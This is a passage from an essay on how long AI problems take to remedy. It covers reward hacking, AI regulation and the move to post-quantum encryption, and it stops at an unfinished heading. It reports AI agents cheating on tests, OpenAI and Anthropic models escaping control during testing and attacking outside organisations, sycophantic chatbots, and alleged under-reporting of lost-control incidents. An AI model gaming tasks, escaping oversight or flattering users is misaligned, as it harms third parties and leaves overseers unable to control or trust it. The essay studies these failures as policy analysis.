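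One of its results looks much more encouraging than METR's test with o3. In preliminary experiments, the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products made models over 100 times less likely to break into computer systems during the same security test. This suggests that much of the danger was in research and testing, where those controls were missing. It doesn't show that models now obey a request not to cheat, because the experiments involved newer models, a whole set of product controls and much more drastic misbehaviour than METR's test. Researchers also said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

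### Why nine years of warning did not produce a remedy

| | Reward hacking |
|---|---|
| First described | 2016 |
| First bite | July 2026 |
| Serious response | by March 2025 |
| Working remedy | none by December 2026 |
| General use | open |
| R | about −16 months |
| L | at least 21 months |
| A | unknown |

The bite is dated here to the Hugging Face attack because that was the first harm that people outside the laboratories could not ignore. Counting the faulty code that customers were already getting in 2025 would move the bite about a year earlier and R closer to zero. The date of the serious response is also a judgement. Researchers had worked on the problem since 2016, but by March 2025 a leading developer was studying it in the kind of model it sold.

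Nine years passed between the 2016 paper and METR's findings. Ten times as many researchers would probably not have made much difference, because they would have had nothing realistic to work on. Inoculation prompting requires a model that understands what permission means, and monitoring requires one that writes out its reasoning, which leading models have done routinely only since late 2024. A researcher in 2016 could not have tested either remedy on a program that steered a boat, or studied why a model cheats when it can explain that cheating is wrong.

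The absence of realistic systems is a weaker excuse for the years after 2019, when OpenAI's summariser was already copying whole sentences because its judges rewarded it. It does not excuse poor tests, which were a failure of effort and attention. Developers could have checked the scoring software, removed impossible tasks and watched for exploits from the start, and the 2016 paper had proposed tripwires. These measures would not have given models better goals, but they might well have prevented the July attack, which grew out of impossible tasks and a shared system that OpenAI had already seen its agents misuse.

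I think the delay in finding a general remedy is mostly due to researchers lacking the systems they needed to study, while much of the harm so far is due to neglect. If that is right, the nine years provided much less useful research time than they appear to, because people could describe the problem long before they could do most of the research. Serious work on realistic models has lasted about two years, with strong commercial reasons to succeed, and has produced several partial remedies. Nobody yet knows whether the lower cheating rates of December 2026 will last when developers give the same models harder tasks.

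## How long AI laws have taken

California sued OpenAI about four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The European Union could not enforce its AI Act's rules on models like OpenAI's until more than five years after it proposed the Act. California was faster mainly because it used existing laws.

The effect of a law's delay depends on what the law does. A law that makes developers work on a problem they have been ignoring ends the response lag, R. One that makes them use an existing remedy shortens the adoption time, A. Laws can do little to shorten the research lead time, L, except by funding research. If nobody knows how to fix a problem, even a government that reacts instantly may only be able to make developers report on it.

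### Laws that came before serious harm

The European Commission published a white paper on regulating AI in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act 14 months later, in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended use, banning a few uses and putting duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and hardly anyone outside the industry was using one at the time. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while Parliament and the member states were still working on the text, and the final version included rules for such models.

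The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its requirements start at different times. The first eight bans took effect in February 2025 (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). Duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 and the rest a year later, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The Commission had asked for the delay partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready.

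American states have moved faster, with shorter laws that require less. State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it that August. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophes and be able to shut their models down. After Governor Newsom vetoed it, Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, which relies on disclosure. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

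New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months after its introduction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers.

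| Law | Proposed | Became law | Duties apply | Authorities can enforce | Proposal to enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | August 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | the same dates | 6 years 7 months to 7 years 3 months |
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | vetoed September 2024 | – | – | – |
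| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| Illinois SB 315 | by early 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | January 2027 | at most 2 years |

Legislators began all of these laws before AI had caused a disaster, so governments do not always wait for one, as the hopeful view holds. But passing a law often takes less than half of the total time. New York will have waited longer for the RAISE Act to take effect than it spent debating and signing it, and the European Commission could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until two years after the EU's AI Act came into force.

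### Responses to visible harm

In late December 2025 and the first weeks of January 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women, and some of children, into sexualised images. A few weeks earlier, the European Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, mainly to simplify and postpone parts of the AI Act. After the scandal, legislators used it to ban AI systems that make such images without consent. The amendment became law in July, and the ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban took effect about eleven months after the scandal, with seven months spent passing the law and four more before it applied.

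This is very fast for the EU. It helped that legislators only had to add two points to an existing AI law, and that an amendment to it was already going through Parliament.

The eleven-month figure also depends on counting from the Grok scandal. In September 2023, more than twenty girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo found that boys had used an app to make fake nude pictures of them. An app called DeepNude had done much the same to photographs of women in 2019. The delay is a little over three years if counted from Almendralejo and more than seven if counted from DeepNude. The Spanish case made news around the world during the last months of EU negotiations on the AI Act, but the EU did not add a ban until a scandal on one of the world's largest social networks prompted it to.

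The response to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face has gone through the courts and regulators. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into OpenAI in September, served the company with a subpoena on the 30th and sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI announced its role in the attack (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

Bonta brought the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, part of which dates from 1872. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI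 told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a spokesman for OpenAI replies that the state has singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also points to the detailed reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

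The fines may not matter much. The state is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total would be far larger if the court counted each misled customer instead. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and is asking a judge to order the company to change its practices. Such an order could force OpenAI to significantly change how it tests its models, but it may be years away if the company fights the case.

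The EU had a law written for AI, but the Commission could not enforce the part on general-purpose models until 2 August, and the attack had ended on 13 July. Anthropic had a similar problem that summer, when a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic both volunteered documents about the incidents. The EU's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report of 14 October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. Publicly, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

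Those investigations may fail because the AI Act exempts research, and both companies were testing models when the agents got out. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act applies to internal research.

| Response | Harm | First formal step | Law passed or case opened | Binding result |
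|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on nudification apps | January 2026, counting from Grok | early 2026 | July 2026 | ban applies from December 2026 |
| California's suit against OpenAI | July 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 | none yet |
| EU investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic | July 2026 | October 2026 | possibly December 2026 or January 2027 | none yet |

Governments therefore reacted to both scandals within months, which is a short R. At least eight states are also suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, partly over sycophancy, because they say the chatbot pretends to be agreeable and compassionate. But so far only the nudification ban has created a new obligation, and it addresses a problem that developers already knew how to reduce.

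### What the laws require

Most of these laws make developers describe their precautions, test their models or report what goes wrong. Fewer make them prevent anything.

| Law | Disclosure and reporting | Testing or audits | Technical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | yes | the developer describes its own | none specified |
| New York RAISE Act | yes | the developer describes its own | none specified |
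| Illinois SB 315 | yes | yearly independent audits from 2028 | none specified |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | yes | the developer tests, and the Commission can too | must reduce serious risks, by any method |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | yes | required before sale | "appropriate" accuracy, robustness and security |
| EU ban on nudification apps | no | no | adequate safeguards against such images |

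The state laws mostly require disclosure. New York's will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). California allows 15 days for incident reports. A company can comply with either law even if its written precautions do not work very well, provided it follows them and describes them honestly.

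The nudification ban is more demanding. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that a provider may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such images, for example safe prompt design or abuse detection. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Legislators could require these safeguards because the methods exist and the weak point, as Casper and Mindermann found, is adoption, which a law can speed up. What counts as "adequate" is not yet settled. According to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), the Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban began.

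Where no good method exists, the AI Act uses vaguer wording. Its rules for high-risk systems list adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must guard against "where appropriate". Researchers have worked on adversarial examples for 12 years without solving them, so in practice a developer can only be expected to use the best partial defence available. Similarly, the Act requires AI-generated content to carry markings that software can recognise, but these must be robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible". Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that generative systems on the market before August 2026 had to comply with this rule from 2 December. Such wording allows the duties to become stricter as research improves, without a new law, but it does not speed up the research.

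When no method exists yet, a law can still require a result and leave companies to find the method. In 1970 the US Congress told car makers to cut certain exhaust emissions by 90% within about five years. They protested that they did not know how. The government gave them extra time, with weaker limits in the meantime, and most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. The law gave the industry a reason to finish developing converters. An engineer had patented one for cars in the 1950s, so the main idea already existed, as it did with training on human feedback.

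The same approach is harder to use on reward hacking or deception. An inspector can measure the carbon monoxide in a car's exhaust, but nobody has an equally reliable way to measure whether a model will cheat on a task it has never seen, particularly if it can tell that someone is testing it. Even METR could not settle on one figure for a model that cheated often, and a regulator would have to choose one and defend it in court. A law could still forbid companies to release a model until they show that it is safe. If L is long, that would stop releases for a long time, and companies would also have to stop or restrict internal use to prevent accidents like the one in July.

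Disclosure laws do less, but they may help with the next problem. If officials had known about OpenAI's other losses of control as they happened, they might have intervened before the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers can also use the reports to decide where to look.

### The argument for waiting

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments' early actions were "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress. Anthropic had supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which require companies to disclose what they are doing. Amodei thinks disclosure was the right first step but is not enough. He wanted binding rules like those for aircraft, with compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could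 then block a model that failed the tests.

Amodei's reasons for not asking for a law earlier are the best case for delay. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic believed that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon or act dangerously on its own, but nobody knew what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Amodei thought a law written then would probably have created a lot of paperwork and missed the most important risks. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

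He also draws on Anthropic's safety policy. He writes that when the company sets itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, it will very likely spend 95% of the effort on requirements of little importance and leave some of the largest risks off the list. The 95% is an illustration, and he does not say how he arrived at it, but Anthropic did have to revise its policy as it learned more. A legislature may take years to correct a mistake that a company can fix quickly.

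The history of AI law partly supports this. If the EU had passed the Commission's 2021 proposal within a year, the law would have had no rules for the models behind ChatGPT. SB 53 has a similar weakness. It counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so that part of the definition does not cover it. Another part covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but it excludes tests designed to bring out such behaviour, and it is unclear whether it applies to this attack. Like SB 53, the AI Act's exemption for research reflects an assumption that the danger starts when people begin to use a product. Legislators writing after July 2026 are less likely to assume this.

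But an early law can also make later ones faster. The EU banned nudification apps within a year because it already had an AI Act to amend and an office to write the guidelines. For the same reason, it could demand information from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, despite the doubts about the research exemption. A government that had waited for certainty would first have had to pass a law and set up a regulator.

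Waiting for better evidence is also much less risky in a place that can legislate quickly. California could enforce SB 53 a year after it was introduced. If officials there wait a year for evidence and then need another year for the law, they use up two years of the warning window. At the speed of the AI Act, the same wait would bring the total to more than six years. Amodei's plan of disclosure first and binding rules later depends on the binding rules coming quickly, but he says Congress can take several years to act.

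His own company's part in that second step has disappointed some of its allies. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before the House and argued that it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. An AI company has an interest in how strict the rules are, so its calls for patience deserve some scepticism even when its argument is good.

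### Congress in December 2026

The federal AI bills of 2026 are a fair test of whether waiting improves a law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They also led the original FRONTIER Act, which had been introduced in the House by late July. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senate proposals ranged from an AI "kill switch" to a ban on superintelligence. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that no vote was scheduled on any of them.

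By then, the July attack had become part of the debate over AI regulation. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and more than a dozen other organisations wrote to the Senate (ARI, 2026). Citing the summer's incidents, they asked for mandatory government standards and mandatory independent audits, and opposed any federal law that would replace strong state laws with weaker rules. The same day, Representative Don Beyer led a call in the House for urgent regulation, as Common Dreams reported in *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026).

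*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Trahan, has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check the models.
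- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, from Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and would let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow.

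Waiting six months improved the bills. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use directly address the gap that the July attack exposed, and a draft written in the spring might well have left them out. But none of the three bills has become law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

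The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if the new Congress passed the act in its first month, which is very unlikely, those measures would not apply until the summer of 2028, two years after the attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's call for binding rules.

The White House has moved faster because it has not waited for Congress. Its AI task force, the SI Force, has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Measures that depend on a president can also end quickly. On his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI.

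## Replacing encryption before it is broken

None of the bills in Congress sets a date for its safety rules to take effect. The United States does have a 2030 deadline for replacing the encryption in federal systems. It could set that deadline because cryptographers have already designed a replacement to withstand large quantum computers, which nobody has built yet. In December 2026, two AI companies announced that their models had found a different threat to some of the old encryption, so the replacement may be needed sooner than planned.

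### How a quantum computer would break a code

When a browser connects to a bank, the two have to agree on a secret key, even if they have had no earlier contact and anyone could be listening. They do this with public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, the best-known system, anyone can multiply two large primes, but there is no known practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from a 600-digit product. Someone who could do so would be able to read the messages and forge digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a software update. Elliptic-curve systems, the other common kind, rely on a different calculation that is just as hard to reverse.

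In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, found a way for a quantum computer to reverse both kinds of calculation. It's easiest to see with a small number such as 15. Take the powers of 2 and divide each by 15. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1 and so on, repeating every four steps. This means that 15 divides 2⁴ − 1, which is equal to

(2² − 1) × (2² + 1) = 3 × 5

So anyone who knows the length of the cycle can work out the factors. For a 600-digit number, the cycle is normally far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can work on a combination of a huge number of powers at once. Shor's method then makes the wrong cycle lengths cancel out, as waves can, leaving the right one.

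The ciphers that scramble a message once both sides have a key are much less vulnerable to quantum computers, and longer keys are enough to protect them. The urgent job is to replace today's public-key cryptography with post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that neither classical nor quantum computers are known to solve efficiently.

### Thirty years from threat to standard

One such system, which Robert McEliece published in 1978, was older than the threat, but modern versions need public keys of at least a quarter of a megabyte, which is awkward for something computers exchange every time they connect. In 2005 Oded Regev introduced a problem called learning with errors, which led to much smaller keys. A set of simple equations such as 3x + 5y = 21 and 2x + y = 7 is easy to solve, but if there are hundreds of unknowns and each answer has a small random error added, nobody knows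 an efficient way to find the unknowns. ML-KEM, the main new standard for agreeing on keys, uses a version of this problem based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its public keys are about a kilobyte.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for candidates in December 2016. It received 82 by the deadline a year later and narrowed them down over several rounds while cryptographers around the world tried to break them. Some attacks came very late. In early 2022, an attack that took a weekend on a laptop broke Rainbow, a signature system that had reached the final group. That July, NIST kept another candidate, SIKE, for further study. Within weeks, two researchers in Belgium showed that an ordinary computer could break it in about an hour, although the idea behind it had gone unbroken since 2011.

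Developing new encryption has to happen partly in sequence, because designers can't respond to an attack until they have seen it, and people trust a system only after it has survived years of attempts to break it. More cryptographers would probably have found some of the attacks sooner, but a competition that ended after two years might have chosen a system that later failed.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
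| 1994 | Shor describes the threat |
| December 2016 | NIST calls for candidates |
| July 2022 | NIST chooses four systems |
| August 2024 | NIST publishes the first three standards |
| 2027 | New US national security systems must support post-quantum methods |
| 2029 | Google's target for its own systems |
| 2030 | US federal deadline, originally 2035 |
| 2031 | British organisations should have moved their most important systems |
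| 2035 | British organisations should have moved everything |

The British dates come from the National Cyber Security Centre's *Timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography*. An executive order in 2026 brought the American deadline forward by five years, according to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

### Mosca's inequality

Waiting to replace encryption until a large quantum computer is nearly ready is risky, because a spy can copy encrypted messages today and store them until a machine can read them. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in October 2026 that adversaries were already doing this, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

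Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, turned this into a simple rule. Let X be the number of years that data must stay secret, Y the number of years needed to migrate to new encryption, and Z the number of years until someone can break the old kind. If

X + Y > Z

it is already too late to protect all the data.

Suppose a hospital has to keep patients' records secret for ten years and needs eight years to replace its encryption, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in year 15. A record sent with the old encryption just before the migration ends in year 8 has to stay secret until year 18, but a spy with a copy can read it three years early. Any record sent with the old encryption after year 5 is exposed in the same way, for up to three years.

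| What needs protecting | X | Y | Z | Z − (X + Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' records | 10 | 8 | 15 | −3 |
| Patients' records, faster migration | 10 | 4 | 15 | +1 |
| Logins | 0 | 8 | 15 | +7 |
| Patients' records, code broken sooner | 10 | 8 | 6 | −12 |
| Logins, code broken sooner | 0 | 8 | 6 | −2 |

Logins can be migrated later because an attacker gains nothing from forging an old login. In the fourth row, X alone is greater than Z, so even an instant migration would fail. Records the hospital had sent during the previous four years would still be sensitive when the encryption was broken, and a spy might already have copies.

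The inequality is a special case of the timing condition, under which the response lag, research lead time and adoption time must together fit within the warning window. Y is the adoption time, A. The window is Z − X because the damage becomes irreversible when someone copies the data, and it is counted from today because nothing has yet caused harm. The inequality has no research term because it applies when a remedy already exists. For the hospital, the window is five years and adoption takes eight, so slack is minus three years. If cryptographers still had to do the nearly eight years of work that went into the NIST standards, slack would be about minus 11 years.

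All of this depends on Z, which nobody knows. Most planners have treated Z as a question of how fast engineers can build quantum computers.

### What the AI companies found

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affected some of the cryptography in use. In a joint statement quoted in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA and two other US agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the faster migration the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

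Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in another joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed, and they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies reported them to the government first, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both had expected to finish migrating their own systems several years from now. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and to migrate critical systems sooner.

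The British agency had been briefed by its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

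Z depends heavily on that last detail. If an attack needs a quantum computer, the discovery may only mean that a smaller one would do. If ordinary computers are enough, attackers don't have to wait for new hardware, and the planned dates could be much too late for some secrets. Outsiders have little information about this, and Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a post by Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed. Prince advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. A quantum computer would break both anyway, so his advice reveals little about the new weaknesses. A weakness can also fall well short of a practical attack, and the experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in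 *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

The companies withheld their methods to give defenders time, but they can't control how long defenders will have. They point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. Two laboratories made similar discoveries within months of each other, so a third could well do the same.

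### A remedy that was ready, partly by luck

Early research clearly helped. If nobody had looked for a replacement until the December warning, the first standards would have appeared in August 2034 at the pace of the NIST competition. Organisations that then took as long to migrate as the US government is allowing itself would have finished around the end of 2040. Alarm would probably have sped up both standardisation and migration, but without a replacement to adopt, Anthropic and OpenAI could not have promised to finish migrating in the first half of 2027.

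The new standards avoid the weaknesses that AI found because they rely on different mathematics, but this was partly luck, since cryptographers had designed them to resist quantum computers. The new standards could have been vulnerable too. On 30 November, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem behind ML-KEM. Whitehouse said that this work was separate from the undisclosed discovery.

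The attack is theoretical for now. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the weakest version of the standard this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, which no computer will ever perform. Older attacks need far fewer steps but are still far out of reach. The result matters because it shows that making these lattices larger in a certain way adds much less security against quantum computers than people had believed. Cryptographers expect improvements to the attack soon, but do not know whether these will threaten the real standards.

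CIRG still recommends moving to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the old systems. It also recommends combining methods based on different mathematics, making each one easy to replace, and standardising more alternatives, even less efficient ones. These alternatives would be useful if someone found a flaw in the first choice, though they can look wasteful until then.

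### Why adoption waited

More than two years after NIST published its standards, most of the planned deadlines are still years away. Some of the delay is hard to avoid. Large organisations often don't know where all their cryptography is, and have to find it before they can replace it. Both ends of a connection need the new methods, so old and new systems must run side by side for a while. During that time, engineers have to check that connections are not falling back to the old methods. NCSC also warns that sensors and industrial controllers may be hard to reach, too weak to run the new software or impossible to update.

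Adoption has been much faster where a few companies control the software. Whitehouse put the share of British internet traffic with post-quantum protection at about 70%. Users got much of that protection through automatic updates. It keeps messages secret, but replacing the certificates that prove a website's or machine's identity will take longer, because organisations have to issue new ones throughout their networks.

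But some of the delay was a choice. Although the standards were ready early, many of the people who needed them waited for stronger evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI had the same standards available in 2024 as in December 2026, but cut years from their schedules once they saw a specific danger. Both have skilled engineers and fairly modern systems, so a hospital or a power company could not necessarily do the same. Whitehouse complained that some organisations had treated Britain's deadlines as optional, partly because a large quantum computer might never arrive.

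| | Public-key encryption |
|---|---|
| First described | 1994 |
| First bite | none publicly known by December 2026 |
| Serious response | 2016 |
| Working remedy | August 2024 |
| General use | open, planned for 2030 to 2035 |
| R | no bite to count from |
| L | 7 years 8 months |
| A | at least 2 years, and 6 to 11 as planned |

Counting from 2016 leaves out the academic work that produced the candidates. With Regev's 2005 paper as the start, L is about 19 years.

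### How far the example carries over to alignment

Shor worked out what a large quantum computer could do to encryption decades before anyone could build one, and cryptographers designed post-quantum cryptography as a defence. This is nearly a counterexample to critics who doubt that anyone can make a technology safe before it exists. It falls short because cryptographers changed the encryption that the machine might attack and never had to control the machine itself.

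Cryptographers also had an unusually exact description of the threat. The laws of quantum mechanics determine what a quantum computer can calculate, whoever builds it. We have no comparable theory of what a future AI system will do. Cryptographers can also state their goal precisely, for example that nobody without the key should be able to learn anything about a message in fewer than 2¹²⁸ steps. Anyone can attack a published design, and others can quickly check whether the attack works. Alignment researchers have no agreed test of this kind.

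A precise goal isn't enough by itself. Researchers defined resistance to small changes in images just as clearly, but have failed to achieve it in 12 years. Besides a precise goal, cryptographers had McEliece's system, a clumsy solution that was already 16 years old when Shor described the problem.

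## The cases compared with the pace of AI progress

Encryption is the only problem described so far for which people had a working remedy before it caused any known harm. In early December 2026, the dates for all six cases were as follows:

| Problem | First described | First bite | Serious response | Working remedy | General use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | by 2016 | 2020 | June 2017 | March 2022 | 2023 |
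| Sycophancy | 2022 | April 2025 | by May 2025 | none yet | open |
| Small changes to images | 2013 | no clear case | 2014 | none yet | open |
| Jailbreaks | 2022 | around the end of 2022 | 2023 | partial, from 2025 | open |
| Reward hacking | 2016 | July 2026 | by March 2025 | none yet | open |
| Public-key encryption | 1994 | none publicly known | 2016 | August 2024 | planned for 2030 to 2035 |

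The gaps between these dates give the response lag (R), the research lead time (L) and the adoption time (A):

| Problem | R | L | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | about −3 years | 4.8 years | about 1 year |
| Sycophancy | about a week | at least 1.6 years | unknown |
| Small changes to images | no bite to count from | at least 12 years | unknown |
| Jailbreaks | up to a year | at least 3 years, or 2 for partial protection | at least a year for partial protection |
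| Reward hacking | about −1.3 years | at least 1.8 years | unknown |
| Public-key encryption | no bite to count from | 7.7 years | at least 2 years, and 6 to 11 as planned |

Developers responded fairly quickly, with R never longer than about a year. Work on two of the problems began before those problems caused serious harm. This is good evidence for the hopeful view. Most of the delay came from the research. The two finished remedies took about five and eight years, and the four open problems have had between 19 months and 12 years of serious work.

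Only one figure for A is complete. A few laboratories adopted training on human feedback (RLHF) in about a year, whereas nearly every organisation that uses computers has to replace its encryption. An alignment remedy might spread quickly among the leading laboratories and slowly everywhere else, as safeguards against jailbreaks have. If developers act only when a law requires them to, the time the law takes adds to the total delay.

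Whether a late response can work varies across the cases. OpenAI could quickly withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update because going back to an earlier version requires no research, so L is zero. This works only if the earlier version is acceptable and the new one has not yet done anything irreversible. Anthropic and OpenAI could promise to replace their encryption within months because cryptographers had already finished the research. Developers had no such remedy ready for sycophancy itself or for reward hacking.

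### Counting the problems that are still open

Averaging L over the two problems with a working remedy gives about six years. This is probably too low, because the problems that researchers solve first tend to be the short ones. If researchers started on ten problems on the same day, and the problems took one year, two years and so on up to ten, they would have solved five after five years. Those five would have taken three years on average, compared with 5.5 for all ten. Counting the other five as if they had ended that day would give an average of four, which is still too low because the time spent so far on an open problem is only a lower bound on L.

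Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial ends while some of the patients are still alive. The simplest way to handle it is to assume that an open problem has the same chance of yielding a remedy in any year. The best estimate is then

average L = total years of work on all the problems / number of remedies found

The six problems have had about 31 years of serious work between them and produced two remedies, so the estimate is 15 years. Both this figure and the simple average change a lot with the choice of start date and the definition of "solved":

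| How to count | Remedies found | Average L of solved problems (years) | Estimate that includes open problems (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As dated above | 2 of 6 | 6 | 15 |
| Partial protection against jailbreaks counts as a remedy | 3 of 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Work on RLHF starts with the first language version, in 2019 | 2 of 6 | 5 | 14 |
| Work on encryption starts with Regev's paper, in 2005 | 2 of 6 | 12 | 21 |
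| Work on reward hacking starts in 2016 | 2 of 6 | 6 | 20 |
| Following instructions stays open, because models still make up facts | 1 of 6 | 8 | 36 |

Even without these choices, two remedies are too few for a precise estimate. A standard 95% range for the 15-year figure runs from about 4 years to more than 120. The estimate also assumes a constant yearly chance of finding a remedy, which is doubtful because serial research may have no chance of success in its early years.

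The choice of cases is also biased in the other direction, because people write papers about stubborn problems and rarely record the faults they fix in an afternoon. These six well-known problems are therefore probably harder than the typical one. They are still a reason not to assume that L will be short, since nobody found a full remedy for any of them within two years of starting serious work. Only one case comes close to that, and only if a late start date is used for RLHF.

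### What a year of delay costs

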